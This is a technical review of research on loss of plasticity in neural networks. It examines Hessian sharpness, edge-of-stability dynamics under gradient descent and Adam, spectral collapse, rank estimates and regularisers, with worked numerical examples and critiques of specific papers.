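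The Lanczos algorithm estimates both ends of the spectrum in one run. It uses the same products but keeps all the vectors and finds the best estimates that any combination of them can give. Starting from (1, 0), it finds the first matrix's eigenvalues, 3 and 1, exactly after two products. However, the code has to store many vectors as large as the network, and rounding errors can produce false copies of the top eigenvalue unless it keeps the vectors perpendicular. Lyle and colleagues used Lanczos on one large batch to approximate the whole distribution of eigenvalues.

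### Which loss

λ₁ is often low on a task the network has just finished learning, whether or not the network can still learn. Tang and colleagues prove that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the correct labels, provided that the derivatives of the scores stay bounded. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that λ₁ usually dropped at the end of training with cross-entropy but not with squared error.

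The same formula gives 0.001 for a network that is confidently wrong. Measuring on the next task before any training on it therefore captures an unusual moment, when the loss is steep but the scores contribute little curvature. As with the signal-to-noise ratio, it helps to measure again once the loss has dropped to that of a uniform guess, and to compare the result with a fresh network at a similar loss.

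Lyle and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a particular task. They asked how the loss would curve if the network had to change its outputs at random:

ℓ(θ) = [f_θ(x) − f̄(x) + ε]²

Here f̄(x) is the network's current output, held fixed, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Every checkpoint starts with an expected loss of 1, and the loss doesn't require labels. Averaged over ε, the Hessian is 2JᵀJ divided by the number of examples, so λ₁ describes how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the parameters. These values of λ₁ aren't comparable with those from a cross-entropy loss.

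### Which data and which parameters

Most papers compute λ₁ on a single batch. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) does this using the PyHessian library. On average, a small batch overestimates the λ₁ of the full dataset. Suppose one example has curvatures of 4 and 0 in two directions and another has 0 and 4. Either example alone gives λ₁ = 4, but their average has a curvature of 2 in both directions, so λ₁ = 2. Using the same batch for every checkpoint keeps this bias roughly constant. Dropout and batch normalisation should also stay fixed during the calculation, or each Hessian-vector product will use a slightly different Hessian.

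For a single layer, the code sets the entries of v outside that layer to zero and discards the same entries of Hv. The resulting eigenvalue can't exceed the one for the whole network and is often lower. For example, if a network had two layers of one parameter each and the Hessian [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the top eigenvalue would be 2 for each layer but 3 for the network, because of the interaction between the layers. In a plain ReLU network, the second part of the cross-entropy Hessian consists entirely of such interactions, so single-layer readings leave it out. Just after a label change, these readings can all be close to zero while λ₁ for the whole network is large.

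Layer readings are still useful for locating a problem, such as the unstable first layer that Baveja and colleagues found.

### Raw or rescaled for Adam

Adam divides each parameter's update by rᵢ, the square root of its running average of squared gradients plus a small constant. A parameter with a small rᵢ takes larger steps, so its curvature matters more. The relevant matrix is the rescaled Hessian, whose entries are

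Hᵢⱼ / √(rᵢrⱼ)

To compute its top eigenvalue, the code divides v by √r before each Hessian-vector product and divides the result by √r afterwards.

Momentum changes the limit as well. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues hold Adam's rᵢ fixed for a moment, treat it as gradient descent with momentum and obtain a limit of

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the decay rate of the running average of gradients. At the default of 0.9, this is 38/η. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same factor and confirms in a one-dimensional case that the loss spikes when the rescaled curvature crosses the limit.

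| Optimiser | Curvature to compare | Limit | At η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Raw λ₁ | 2/η | 2,000 |
| Gradient descent with a running sum of gradients, decay 0.9 | Raw λ₁ | 3.8/η | 3,800 |
| RMSprop (rescaling as in Adam, no momentum) | Rescaled λ₁ | 2/η | 2,000 |
| Adam, β₁ = 0.9 | Rescaled λ₁ | 38/η | 38,000 |

Baveja and colleagues use a shortcut that multiplies the raw λ₁ by an average effective step size, η divided by the root mean square of the √v̂ values (v̂ is the running average of squared gradients). This works if rᵢ is similar for all parameters. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, with rᵢ of 1 and 0.001. The rescaled curvatures are 100 and 1,000, so the second parameter limits the step. The shortcut gives about 141, a seventh of the true value, because it uses the largest raw curvature, which belongs to the first parameter. The full calculation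 is safer when gradients differ widely between layers.

### The edge of stability

Training pushes λ₁ towards a value that depends on the step size η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that λ₁ kept rising while it was below 2/η, apart from short dips and a drop late in training with cross-entropy loss. They call this progressive sharpening and don't know why it happens. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

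One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, λ₁ climbed to 2/η = 200. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic example predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which λ₁ stayed at or just above 200 and the loss went up and down from step to step while still falling over longer periods.

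A network at the edge is training normally, and its λ₁ mostly reflects η. When the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, λ₁ immediately began rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. The differences between step sizes were largest for VGG, a standard convolutional image network, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. With steps small enough to follow a smooth path, λ₁ rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Keeping η below 2/λ₁ for the whole run would have taken at least 16,622 steps. The high λ₁ here results from training with small steps and is not evidence of damage.

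The product ηλ₁/2, where η is the learning rate, is easier to interpret than λ₁ alone. With full-batch gradient descent, a value near 1 means that the network is at the edge of stability, and a value well below 1 means that curvature isn't limiting the steps. Mini-batch training has no such fixed reference value. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both lead to a lower λ₁, so changing either setting can move λ₁ without any change in plasticity.

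With full-batch Adam, by contrast, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the rescaled λ₁ settles at 38/η while the raw λ₁ keeps rising. When the rescaled λ₁ crosses 38/η, the parameters oscillate and the gradients grow. The larger gradients raise rᵢ, which lowers the rescaled λ₁ and ends the oscillation. The network then moves into regions of higher raw curvature. At a larger step size, it sometimes escaped to a flatter region instead. When an image classifier was trained on ImageNet with mini-batches, the rescaled λ₁ stayed below 38/η and was lower for smaller batches.

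They also found that Adam reaches sharper solutions when the step size is small or when the average of squared gradients has a short memory. Lyle and colleagues prevented the Adam collapse described earlier partly by shortening this memory, so the healthy run could end up with a higher raw λ₁ than one with the default setting.

### A flat point beside a steep wall

λ₁ describes the loss at a single point, and an optimiser's step may be too long for that description to hold. Tang and colleagues studied this with six combinations of network and task, all trained with a variant of Adam. Just before a loss spike, they computed the loss along the direction of Adam's update. Close to the current minimum the loss was flat and quadratic, but a little farther out it rose like a wall. A typical update was about as long as the flat part was wide.

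Cross-entropy produces this shape when a network is confident. Suppose the correct class scores 17 higher than the only other class, and this gap shrinks by 100 per unit of movement s in some direction. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−17 + 100s)). At s = 0 its curvature is about 0.0004, so the direction looks almost flat. A quadratic approximation at s = 0 predicts a loss below 0.00001 at s = 0.2, but the actual loss there is about 3.

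A near-zero λ₁ once the network has finished learning a task is thus not evidence that large steps are safe. Evaluating the loss at a few distances along the next update, up to its full length, takes only forward passes and would reveal a steep rise in the loss.

### Rescaling the weights

Different weights can give the same function and very different values of λ₁. Take a network with one input, one weight a, a second weight b after it and no activation function. It should output 1 when the input is 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Its Hessian is

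[[b², 2ab − 1], [2ab − 1, a²]]

Wherever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². At a = b = 1, λ₁ is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, λ₁ is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. The same rescaling is possible in a ReLU network, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output.

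This makes λ₁ misleading for comparing two functions, for example to predict how well they generalise, but the difference matters for trainability under plain gradient descent, where the largest stable step is 1 in the balanced network and 0.02 in the other. Adam reduces this gap but doesn't close it. If the gradients that built up rᵢ came from errors of a similar size, the rescaled λ₁ in this example is proportional to |a| + |b|, which is 2 in the balanced network and 10.1 in the other.

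*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) deals with the problem by using a Hessian adapted to the size of the parameters. One common version multiplies each entry Hᵢⱼ by |θᵢθⱼ|. For the example above, this gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at both points, so λ₁ = 2 for both. The adapted value describes the effect of changing every weight by the same percentage. It is better for comparing functions, but it no longer gives the step-size limit of gradient descent.

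When normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its incoming weights, doubling those weights leaves the function unchanged and divides their curvature by four. Weight growth during long training can therefore make the network look flatter. Width also matters when comparing networks. *The Importance of Being Lazy* changes the learning rate with width and scales the sharpness to compensate, because a lower sharpness and a proportionally higher learning rate would cancel out.

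### Gradient descent against a random walk

Lyle and colleagues tested whether λ₁ rises because of gradient descent or just because the parameters leave their carefully chosen starting values. They trained a network by plain mini-batch gradient descent on a simple game built from MNIST digits, in which an agent earns a reward for naming the digit it sees. The targets depended on the agent's own earlier predictions, as in other reinforcement learning, and changed every 5,000 steps. A second copy of the network started from the same parameters and, at every step, moved the same distance as the trained copy but in a random direction.

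The researchers computed the Hessian for a random change of the outputs, as described above, because the loss on the game would differ between the two copies. The largest eigenvalue rose in both copies, but much faster under gradient descent. Training had moved the network to a region where an arbitrary new target was harder to fit than after random disturbance.

The two copies may have ended up at different distances from their starting point, even though they took equal steps. Random steps largely cancel out, so after 10,000 of them a network is only about 100 step lengths from its start. Gradient steps that keep pointing in similar directions can carry it much farther. Distance may therefore explain part of the faster growth, and part of the interference between examples that appeared only in the trained copy. Moving a third copy in a straight random line to the same distance as the trained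 one would separate the effect of distance from the effect of training.

Lyle and colleagues also found that, of the changes they tested, those meant to smooth the loss, including layer normalisation, preserved plasticity best. In a convolutional network trained on a regression loss, layer normalisation prevented the rise in λ₁ seen without it, though the scale effect of normalisation could account for some of that. In the Atari agents, they saw no obvious correlation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and the score, but they had only one run per game.

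### Does high sharpness go with lost plasticity?

Recent experiments support the link between λ₁ and plasticity in some settings. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* measured λ₁ after each change of task, for a fully connected network on random MNIST labels and for a small language model on letter ciphers. The more gradual the change, the lower λ₁ was, and networks whose tasks changed gradually kept more of their plasticity. They also had fewer dormant units, and their internal representations changed more from one task to the next. Because all of these varied together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered for plasticity.

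*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way λ₁ can grow during training. The agents it studies sample each action a from a normal distribution whose mean μ is set by a network and whose standard deviation is s. The logarithm of an action's probability contains the term −(a − μ)²/(2s²), whose curvature in μ has size 1/s². The paper proves that, under certain conditions, λ₁ is expected to grow in proportion to 1/s² as s approaches zero. If an agent became more certain and s fell from 1 to 0.1, λ₁ would rise a hundredfold, which could make learning unstable at a fixed step size. But this rise comes from the agent's loss, so the same network might still fit a different kind of target easily. Measuring λ₁ for a loss whose target is a random change to the outputs would show whether the network itself has become harder to train.

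*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* attributes the poor accuracy at steep negative slopes to unstable optimisation, because λ₁ spiked there. This evidence is weaker than it appears. The spikes occurred in functions with smooth negative tails, such as ELU, and those functions came closest to the best accuracy at average slopes above 1, within the range where λ₁ was least stable. The leaky ReLU family lost accuracy at slopes above about 0.9, yet its λ₁ stayed comparatively stable.

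Baveja and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. They trained two networks on a series of random-label MNIST tasks, with identical settings except for the negative slope of their leaky ReLUs, which was 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. Sharpness rose in both, but only the network with a slope of 0.7 lost its trainability almost completely. Rising sharpness alone would not have distinguished them. A slope of 0.7 is also within the range that worked best in the activation-function study, which used a convolutional network and real classes, so neither slope nor sharpness determines the outcome by itself. Baveja and colleagues then tracked how much sharpness fluctuates over time instead of its level.

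For language models, higher sharpness may even go with greater plasticity. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) asked why longer pretraining can make a model lose more of its general abilities during fine-tuning. They trace this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which lets sharpness rise, as it did when Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size. A sharper model is closer to its stability limit at any given fine-tuning step size. They argue that this makes it more likely to learn new features and overwrite old ones, and describe such models as more plastic.

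Their direct experiments tested the effect of step size by fine-tuning four language models of about a billion parameters each on the same dialogue data. At the same training loss, models trained with larger steps did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved farther from the original. In a toy network with 100 features, runs that spent more time in sharp regions also forgot more. These results show how readily a model changes, including for the worse. They don't measure how much a model can reduce its loss in a fixed number of steps, so they don't contradict the random-label experiments. But they do show that a higher λ₁ doesn't always mean a less plastic network.

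Sharpness measures curvature only along the top Hessian eigenvector, but *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* identifies the disappearance of curvature in other directions as a central cause of plasticity loss.

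## Hessian rank and the disappearance of curvature

Researchers seem to disagree about whether the loss surface of a network that can no longer learn has become too sharp or too flat. Lyle and colleagues found that gradient descent sharpens the loss surface of new tasks as well as the current one, and *FIRE* (2026), a paper on partly reinitialising networks before new data arrive, names this sharpening as a main cause of plasticity loss. Lewandowski and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues, however, argue that curvature disappears in most directions.

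Both descriptions can fit the same network, because the Hessian has as many eigenvalues as the network has parameters and λ₁ is only the largest. Prakash and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the two-class ImageNet tasks and estimated the distribution of its Hessian eigenvalues at the start of new tasks. At task 50 the Hessian had a broad band of positive eigenvalues. By task 300 most of them had shrunk to about zero, and only a few isolated ones remained. Prakash and colleagues call this spectral collapse.

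### Sharp in a few directions, flat in the rest

Suppose a quadratic loss has 1,000 parameters, with a top Hessian eigenvalue λ₁ of 20 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. After long training, λ₁ is still 20 but the others have fallen to 0.001. The largest stable step size is still 2/λ₁ = 0.1. With η = 0.09, 50 steps of gradient descent used to cover 99% of the distance to the minimum in each of the 999 directions, but now they cover 0.45%.

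A rise in λ₁ would slow learning in these flat directions further, because it lowers the largest stable step size. At that step size, the speed of learning in a flat direction depends on the ratio of its curvature to λ₁, which falls when λ₁ rises or the direction flattens.

The loss may still fall steadily along a direction without curvature, so it matters why the curvature disappeared. As described in the previous section, the main part of the cross-entropy Hessian is JᵀCJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's scores and C the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores. If moving the parameters in some direction no longer changes any score, J maps that direction to zero. The curvature and the slope are then both zero, as they are for the incoming weights of a dead unit, and gradient descent can't use the direction. But C also shrinks to almost zero when the network's predictions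 are very confident. If those predictions are wrong, the slope stays steep, and gradient descent can still make progress. Counting curved directions doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### What counts as a curved direction

The rank of the Hessian is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. Rounding errors make almost every computed eigenvalue non-zero, so researchers use various approximate counts.

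Lewandowski and colleagues sort the singular values of the Hessian, which are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and count how many of the largest are needed for their sum to exceed 99% of the total. Wang and colleagues do the same with the squared singular values. Prakash and colleagues use the ε-rank, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold ε. They also use an entropy-based rank for a layer's activations, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value's share of the sum of the singular values.

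The table shows these counts for a Hessian with one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, and for two altered versions of it.

| Count | Original | Every eigenvalue divided by 100 | Largest raised to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% rank, squared values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% rank, unsquared values | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| Entropy-based rank | 20 | 20 | 1.1 |
| ε-rank with ε = 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

In the original Hessian, the largest eigenvalue contributes 10,000 of the 10,099 total when the eigenvalues are squared, so it alone accounts for just over 99%. Without squaring, it contributes only 100 of 199, and reaching 99% takes 98 more eigenvalues. Two papers could therefore report "99% Hessian ranks" of 1 and 99 for the same network.

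The last column shows how the two accounts of plasticity loss can be confused. The unsquared 99% rank falls from 99 to 1 because λ₁ has grown, although no other direction has lost any curvature. A falling 99% rank can therefore indicate sharpening rather than flattening. Plotting λ₁ and the ε-rank alongside the 99% rank distinguishes the two cases, but the ε-rank depends on the scale of the loss. Dividing the loss by 100 reduces the ε-rank from 100 to 1.

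### Estimating the rank

To avoid computing the full Hessian, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with a sum over m examples:

H ≈ Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = GGᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of one example and G is the matrix with these gradients as columns. GGᵀ is as large as the Hessian, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix GᵀG, the m × m matrix of dot products between the examples' gradients. With 100 to 128 examples, computing these eigenvalues is almost instant. The eigenvalues of GᵀG are the squares of the singular values of G, so the 99% rank computed from the squared singular values of G equals the 99% rank computed from the unsquared eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

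The estimate of Hessian rank can't exceed the number of examples, so with 128 examples it can detect at most 128 directions out of a million. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore divide the estimate by its maximum and look only at how it changes over time.

A more serious problem is that the Gram matrix contains slopes, not curvatures. Lewandowski and colleagues justify using it in place of the Hessian by arguing that any direction where the Hessian is flat is perpendicular to every example's gradient. This holds for directions that don't affect the scores, but not in general. An example the network gets confidently wrong has a steep slope but almost no curvature, and one it fits perfectly under squared error has no slope but does have curvature.

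This difference shows up at the start of a new random-label task. Most examples are confidently wrong, so they contribute to the Gram matrix but add little to JᵀCJ. About one example in ten keeps its old label by chance and has almost no gradient, which can lower the estimated rank by up to a tenth compared with a fresh network. As with λ₁, it helps to measure the rank again when the loss equals that of a uniform guess.

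Lewandowski and colleagues checked their estimate against the exact Hessian in a network small enough to allow it, with 36 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. The relative ranks of the two agreed closely during the first few tasks, when the network was losing plasticity. They differed more later, but the estimate still followed the overall trend.

Prakash and colleagues instead estimate the density of the Hessian's eigenvalues, meaning the share of them that lies in each range:

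1. Draw a random vector and run the Lanczos algorithm from it for a fixed number of Hessian-vector products.
2. Lanczos returns a small matrix. Its eigenvalues mark positions in the spectrum, and each comes with a weight that estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues near that position.
3. Replace each position with a narrow bell curve of that weight, and average the result over several random vectors.

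The area under the curve above ε is then the ε-rank divided by the number of parameters. Prakash and colleagues used 2,000 examples for each measurement. This method works with the true Hessian and isn't limited by the number of examples, but it needs many Hessian-vector products.

Lewandowski and colleagues rejected Lanczos because it finds the largest and smallest eigenvalues efficiently but not those in between. The density partly avoids this problem because it needs only the share of eigenvalues in a range, not each value. It still can't distinguish an eigenvalue from zero if it is closer to zero than the width of the bell curves, so ε should be several times that width.

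### Rank as an explanation for lost plasticity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that networks lose plasticity because they lose directions of curvature. They tested earlier explanations first, on the 1,280-image random-label task, by changing only the activation function and averaging over 30 runs. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity on this task, while tanh networks and networks with no activation function didn't. Each of the earlier explanations failed for at least one network:

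- **Smaller updates:** the average update grew in the leaky ReLU network while its error rose.
- **Dormant units:** dormancy didn't increase in the leaky ReLU network. The researchers measured it by how unevenly activation was spread over the units, not with the dormant score.
- **Lower rank of the last hidden layer's activations:** this rank fell in the tanh network, which kept learning.
- **Larger weights:** the weights grew throughout training in the network with no activation function, which kept learning, and levelled off in the ReLU network, which didn't.

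They also added a penalty that kept the activation rank of a leaky ReLU network high. The network's error still rose, even over a stretch of tasks in which the rank was increasing.

The Hessian rank, measured at the start of each new task, was a better indicator of lost plasticity on four benchmarks: shuffled-pixel MNIST, random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 500 two-class ImageNet tasks. It fell where the error at the end of each task rose and stayed constant where the error did. In a longer run on the 1,280 images, the tanh network eventually lost plasticity as well, and its Hessian rank fell while its activation rank stayed constant. Wider and deeper networks and longer training on each task delayed the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it.

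This is strong evidence that the indicator is consistent, but a drop in rank at the start of a task that ends badly doesn't show whether the network lost rank or the ability to learn first. Rank and performance also both drift from task to task, which alone would make them correlate. Lewandowski and colleagues say they don't know what makes networks lose curvature.

To preserve curvature, they propose the Wasserstein regulariser, a penalty that keeps the distribution of each layer's weights close to its initial distribution. It sorts the current and initial weights separately, then sums the squared differences between matching positions. For example, if a layer's initial weights were (−1, 0, 2) and are now (2, −1, 0), the penalty is zero because the sorted lists are the same. The regenerative regulariser of Kumar and colleagues compares each weight with its own initial value and would give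 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The Wasserstein regulariser therefore lets individual weights move much farther.

The Wasserstein regulariser reached the lowest error on random-label CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, and did about as well as the regenerative regulariser on MNIST. It was also less sensitive to its strength setting than weight decay was. Both regularisers kept the Hessian rank up. The researchers measured the rank on the loss without the penalty, because the penalty's own curvature would otherwise have counted towards it.

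### The ε-rank condition, step by step

Prakash and colleagues derive a reason why a low rank should stop a network from learning. They simplify a ReLU network with one hidden layer by fixing which units are on for each input and fixing the output weights. Only the incoming weights of the hidden layer can change, so the predictions are a linear function of the trainable weights. For squared error, the argument runs as follows:

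1. Let r be the list of errors, meaning predictions minus targets. Each step of gradient descent turns r into (I − ηK)r, where K = JJᵀ and I is the identity matrix. K has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Hessian of this loss.
2. Split r into parts along the eigenvectors of K. One step multiplies the part with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, and T steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, where the raised T is the number of steps.
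3. Call a direction fast if T steps shrink its error to a fraction γ or less. This requires λ to be at least ε = (1 − γ^(1/T))/η, or roughly −ln γ/(ηT). The ε-rank is the number of fast directions.
4. At least a fraction γ of the error in the slow directions remains after T steps. To reach a loss of v, the error in those directions must therefore be small at the start.

Step 4 gives the condition

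(share of ‖r‖² in fast directions at the start) ≥ 1 − 2v/(γ²‖r‖²)

The paper prints the right-hand side with different powers, but the steps of its proof lead to this version. For example, if η = 0.01, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, directions with an eigenvalue of at least 0.23 are fast. If ‖r‖² starts at 100 and the target loss v is 0.05, at least 90% of the initial squared error must lie in fast directions.

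The condition depends on which directions the errors lie in as well as on the rank. Random labels spread the errors over all directions, so about 90% of the eigenvalues would need to be above 0.23. If the new task resembles an earlier one, the errors may lie mostly in the few directions that are still fast, in which case a low rank does little harm. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because errors in fast directions may not shrink enough.

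The threshold ε connects the two accounts of plasticity loss because it can depend on λ₁. The proof assumes that ηλ₁ is at most 1. At the largest step size this allows, ε is about λ₁/435 in the example, so a tenfold rise in λ₁ makes ε ten times higher and turns some fast directions into slow ones. If the step size is fixed and remains stable, ε doesn't depend on λ₁, so only the shrinking of the other eigenvalues matters.

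For cross-entropy, C^(1/2) K C^(1/2) replaces K and weights each score by the curvature of its loss. Prakash and colleagues trained the simplified network on shuffled-pixel MNIST and found that its training accuracy fell together with the ε-rank of this weighted matrix, while the ε-rank of K stayed roughly constant. They also prove that in a very wide network shuffling the pixels doesn't change K on average, so the shuffles themselves can't explain the collapse.

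They attribute the collapse to low-rank features built up during earlier tasks. That explanation doesn't fit the simplified network, because J depends only on the inputs, the on-off pattern and the output weights, and training changes none of these. The collapse must come from C, which shrinks as predictions become more confident. A real network may also lose curvature through J, but this experiment doesn't show it.

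### Testing a regulariser aimed at the rank

Prakash and colleagues designed L2-ER to prevent spectral collapse. It combines weight decay (L2) with a penalty that raises the entropy-based rank of each layer's activations (ER). The ER penalty relies on KFAC, which approximates JᵀCJ for one layer as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its output. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two matrices' ranks. If the input matrix has rank 50 and the gradient matrix has rank 10, the approximation has rank 500. Raising the input matrix's rank to 100 doubles this to 1,000.

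They compared L2-ER with other methods on four problems, using five random seeds for each (ten for ImageNet). In the last problem, a simulated ant walks on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps.

| Method | Shuffled MNIST | Two-class ImageNet | Growing CIFAR-100 | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| ER alone | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| L2 alone | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
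| Layer normalisation and L2 | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Continual backpropagation | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| L2-ER | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

L2-ER was the only method that preserved plasticity on all four. The result for L2 alone on ImageNet is uncertain, because the paper also lists L2 among the methods that preserved plasticity there in its comparison of spectra.

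Across these methods, including continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units and doesn't target the Hessian, networks that kept learning had a broad band of eigenvalues and those that stopped had only a few isolated ones. On ImageNet, test accuracy at the end of a task also rose with the ε-rank (ε = 0.03) at its start. This result supports the claim that collapse precedes failure within each task, but it doesn't show that the rank starts to fall several tasks before accuracy does. Test accuracy also depends on generalisation, which the ε-rank condition doesn't cover.

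The link was weak over the full sequence of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks and clearer over the first ten. Each task adds five classes, so half of the classes are new in the second task but only one in twenty in the last. At the start of the last task, the network already fits 95 of the 100 classes, so its ε-rank is low for the same reason that any trained network's is low at the end of a task. Checkpoint ranks can therefore be compared only between tasks with a similar share of new data.

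### Does preserving rank preserve plasticity?

Regularisers that preserve both the rank and the ability to learn are weaker evidence of a causal link between the two than they seem, because they change much else. Weight decay and the Wasserstein regulariser also limit the growth of the weights, which affects the size of the scores, the confidence of the predictions and Adam's effective step size. Any of these could preserve both. *FIRE* pushes each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, and proves that this limits the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, raises the rank of the activations and reduces the number of dormant units. If such a network keeps learning, we can't tell which of these changes is responsible.

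The results for L2-ER support the same conclusion. Its rank penalty failed on all four problems when used alone, while weight decay alone worked on three. Raising the activation rank also didn't rescue the leaky ReLU network of Lewandowski and colleagues. The rank penalty may still help when combined with weight decay, as it seems to have done on ImageNet. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that spectral collapse plays a causal role is empirical.

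A stronger test would change the spectrum directly and hold the rest of the network as constant as possible. *SingularClip* comes closest, although it manipulates the singular values of the weight matrices and not the Hessian. The researchers initialised every weight matrix with d singular values of 1 and the rest around 0.00001, then rescaled the matrices to the same overall size. Networks with smaller d needed more steps to fit a subset of MNIST perfectly. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the error signal by its transposed weight matrix, so the parts of the signal in directions with tiny singular values barely reach the earlier layers. This shows that a lopsided spectrum can slow learning, but not that the collapse seen in ordinary training is severe enough to do so, and a singular value of 0.00001 is extreme.

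The same paper argues that limiting only the largest singular value isn't enough, since the others can still shrink. Its method clips every singular value to the range 1/c to c at regular intervals, with c = 2 for supervised tasks.

A network whose Hessian spectrum hasn't collapsed may still be unable to learn, even if a collapsed spectrum does prevent learning. Wang and colleagues found that Hessian rank predicted future learning less accurately than a score computed from the gradient. In an experiment by Baveja and colleagues, a network trained with weight decay kept a high Hessian rank while its accuracy fell to chance.

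## Combining noise and curvature into a limit on the step size

Baveja and colleagues argue that no single indicator explains loss of trainability. Their counterexamples include the network trained with weight decay that kept a high Hessian rank while failing to learn. They combine gradient noise and fluctuations in sharpness into a limit on each layer's step size, and build a scheduler that keeps steps below it.

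### Six indicators that fail

All their experiments use random labels on MNIST. They drew 21,000 images once and gave every image a new random label at the start of each task. They trained a two-layer network of width 256 on these images with Adam, using batches of 256 and usually a learning rate of 0.001. The main runs have 40 tasks of 250 epochs each, with results averaged over three random seeds. They tuned the hyperparameters for only one task, because a network that learns continually can't be rerun to retune them.

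For each of six indicators, they compared two networks whose ability to learn is not explained by that indicator. The weight norm is the length of the vector of all weights, and the gradient-to-parameter ratio is the gradient's length divided by the weight norm. Unit-sign entropy measures how much the sign of a unit's weighted sum varies over the inputs. If the sum is positive on a fraction p of the inputs, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is highest at p = ½ and zero for a unit that is always on or always off.

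| Indicator | What it did | Network that lost trainability | Network that kept more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian rank | Stayed high in both | Weight decay | Wasserstein regulariser |
| Unit-sign entropy | Steady in the failing network, lower in the other | Batch normalisation and weight decay | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.3 |
| Sharpness | Rose in both | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.7 | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.3 |
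| Weight norm | Grew in both | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.7 | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.3 |
| Gradient norm | Fell in both, faster in the network that kept learning | Batch normalisation and weight decay | Wasserstein regulariser |
| Gradient-to-parameter ratio | Fell in both | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | No activation function |

These pairs show that none of the six indicators is enough on its own to explain, across settings, whether a network can learn. They don't show how often each indicator fails, because Baveja and colleagues present only pairs that disagree. The six don't include the fraction of dead units.

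Some of the pairs are less clear than the table suggests. For the Hessian rank, the paper's text gives an accuracy of about 0.1 for the network with weight decay and about 0.65 for the other. But in the first version of the paper, Baveja and colleagues plot both networks on an accuracy axis that runs only from 0.50 to 0.70. Another plot in that version shows a network with weight decay, at the same learning rate of 0.0001, with accuracies between 0.50 and 0.62. Unless they reran the pair, the reported collapse to 0.1 was a modest decline. Their Hessian rank is also the estimate from per-example gradients, here with 100 examples, so the pair shows that the estimate fails, but not necessarily that the true rank does.

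The first version also describes the entropy pair differently. In that version, accuracy fell in both networks, and the leaky ReLU network's entropy dropped only slightly. The axis of the gradient-norm plot is labeled "update norm", which differs from the gradient norm under Adam.

### The limit from gradient noise

Baveja and colleagues replace R with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the step-size limit (2/β)·R and call the result the noise-critical step size. This raises the limit by a factor of 1 + SNR, or about 2 early in training, when their SNR is near 1.

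They then compare the effective step size with the ratio itself and leave out 2/β, which ties the limit to the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes every gradient 100 times larger. This changes neither the signal-to-noise ratio nor Adam's updates, apart from the effects of Adam's small constant and any weight decay. But the effective step size, η/√v̂, falls to a hundredth of its value, so a network that exceeded the limit at every step might now never exceed it. With 2/β included, the result wouldn't change, because β also grows a hundredfold and lowers the limit by the same factor.

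The missing factor is far from 1. In the first version's plot of the two leaky ReLU networks, λ₁ is between about 1,000 and 4,000, so 2/β would be between about 0.0005 and 0.002.

The effective step size is hard to interpret because it depends on the formula used. To compare it with the limit, Baveja and colleagues average η/√v̂ over a layer's parameters, but to rescale the sharpness, they divide η by the root mean square of √v̂. For two parameters with √v̂ of 1 and 0.001, at η = 0.001, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.0014, about 350 times less.

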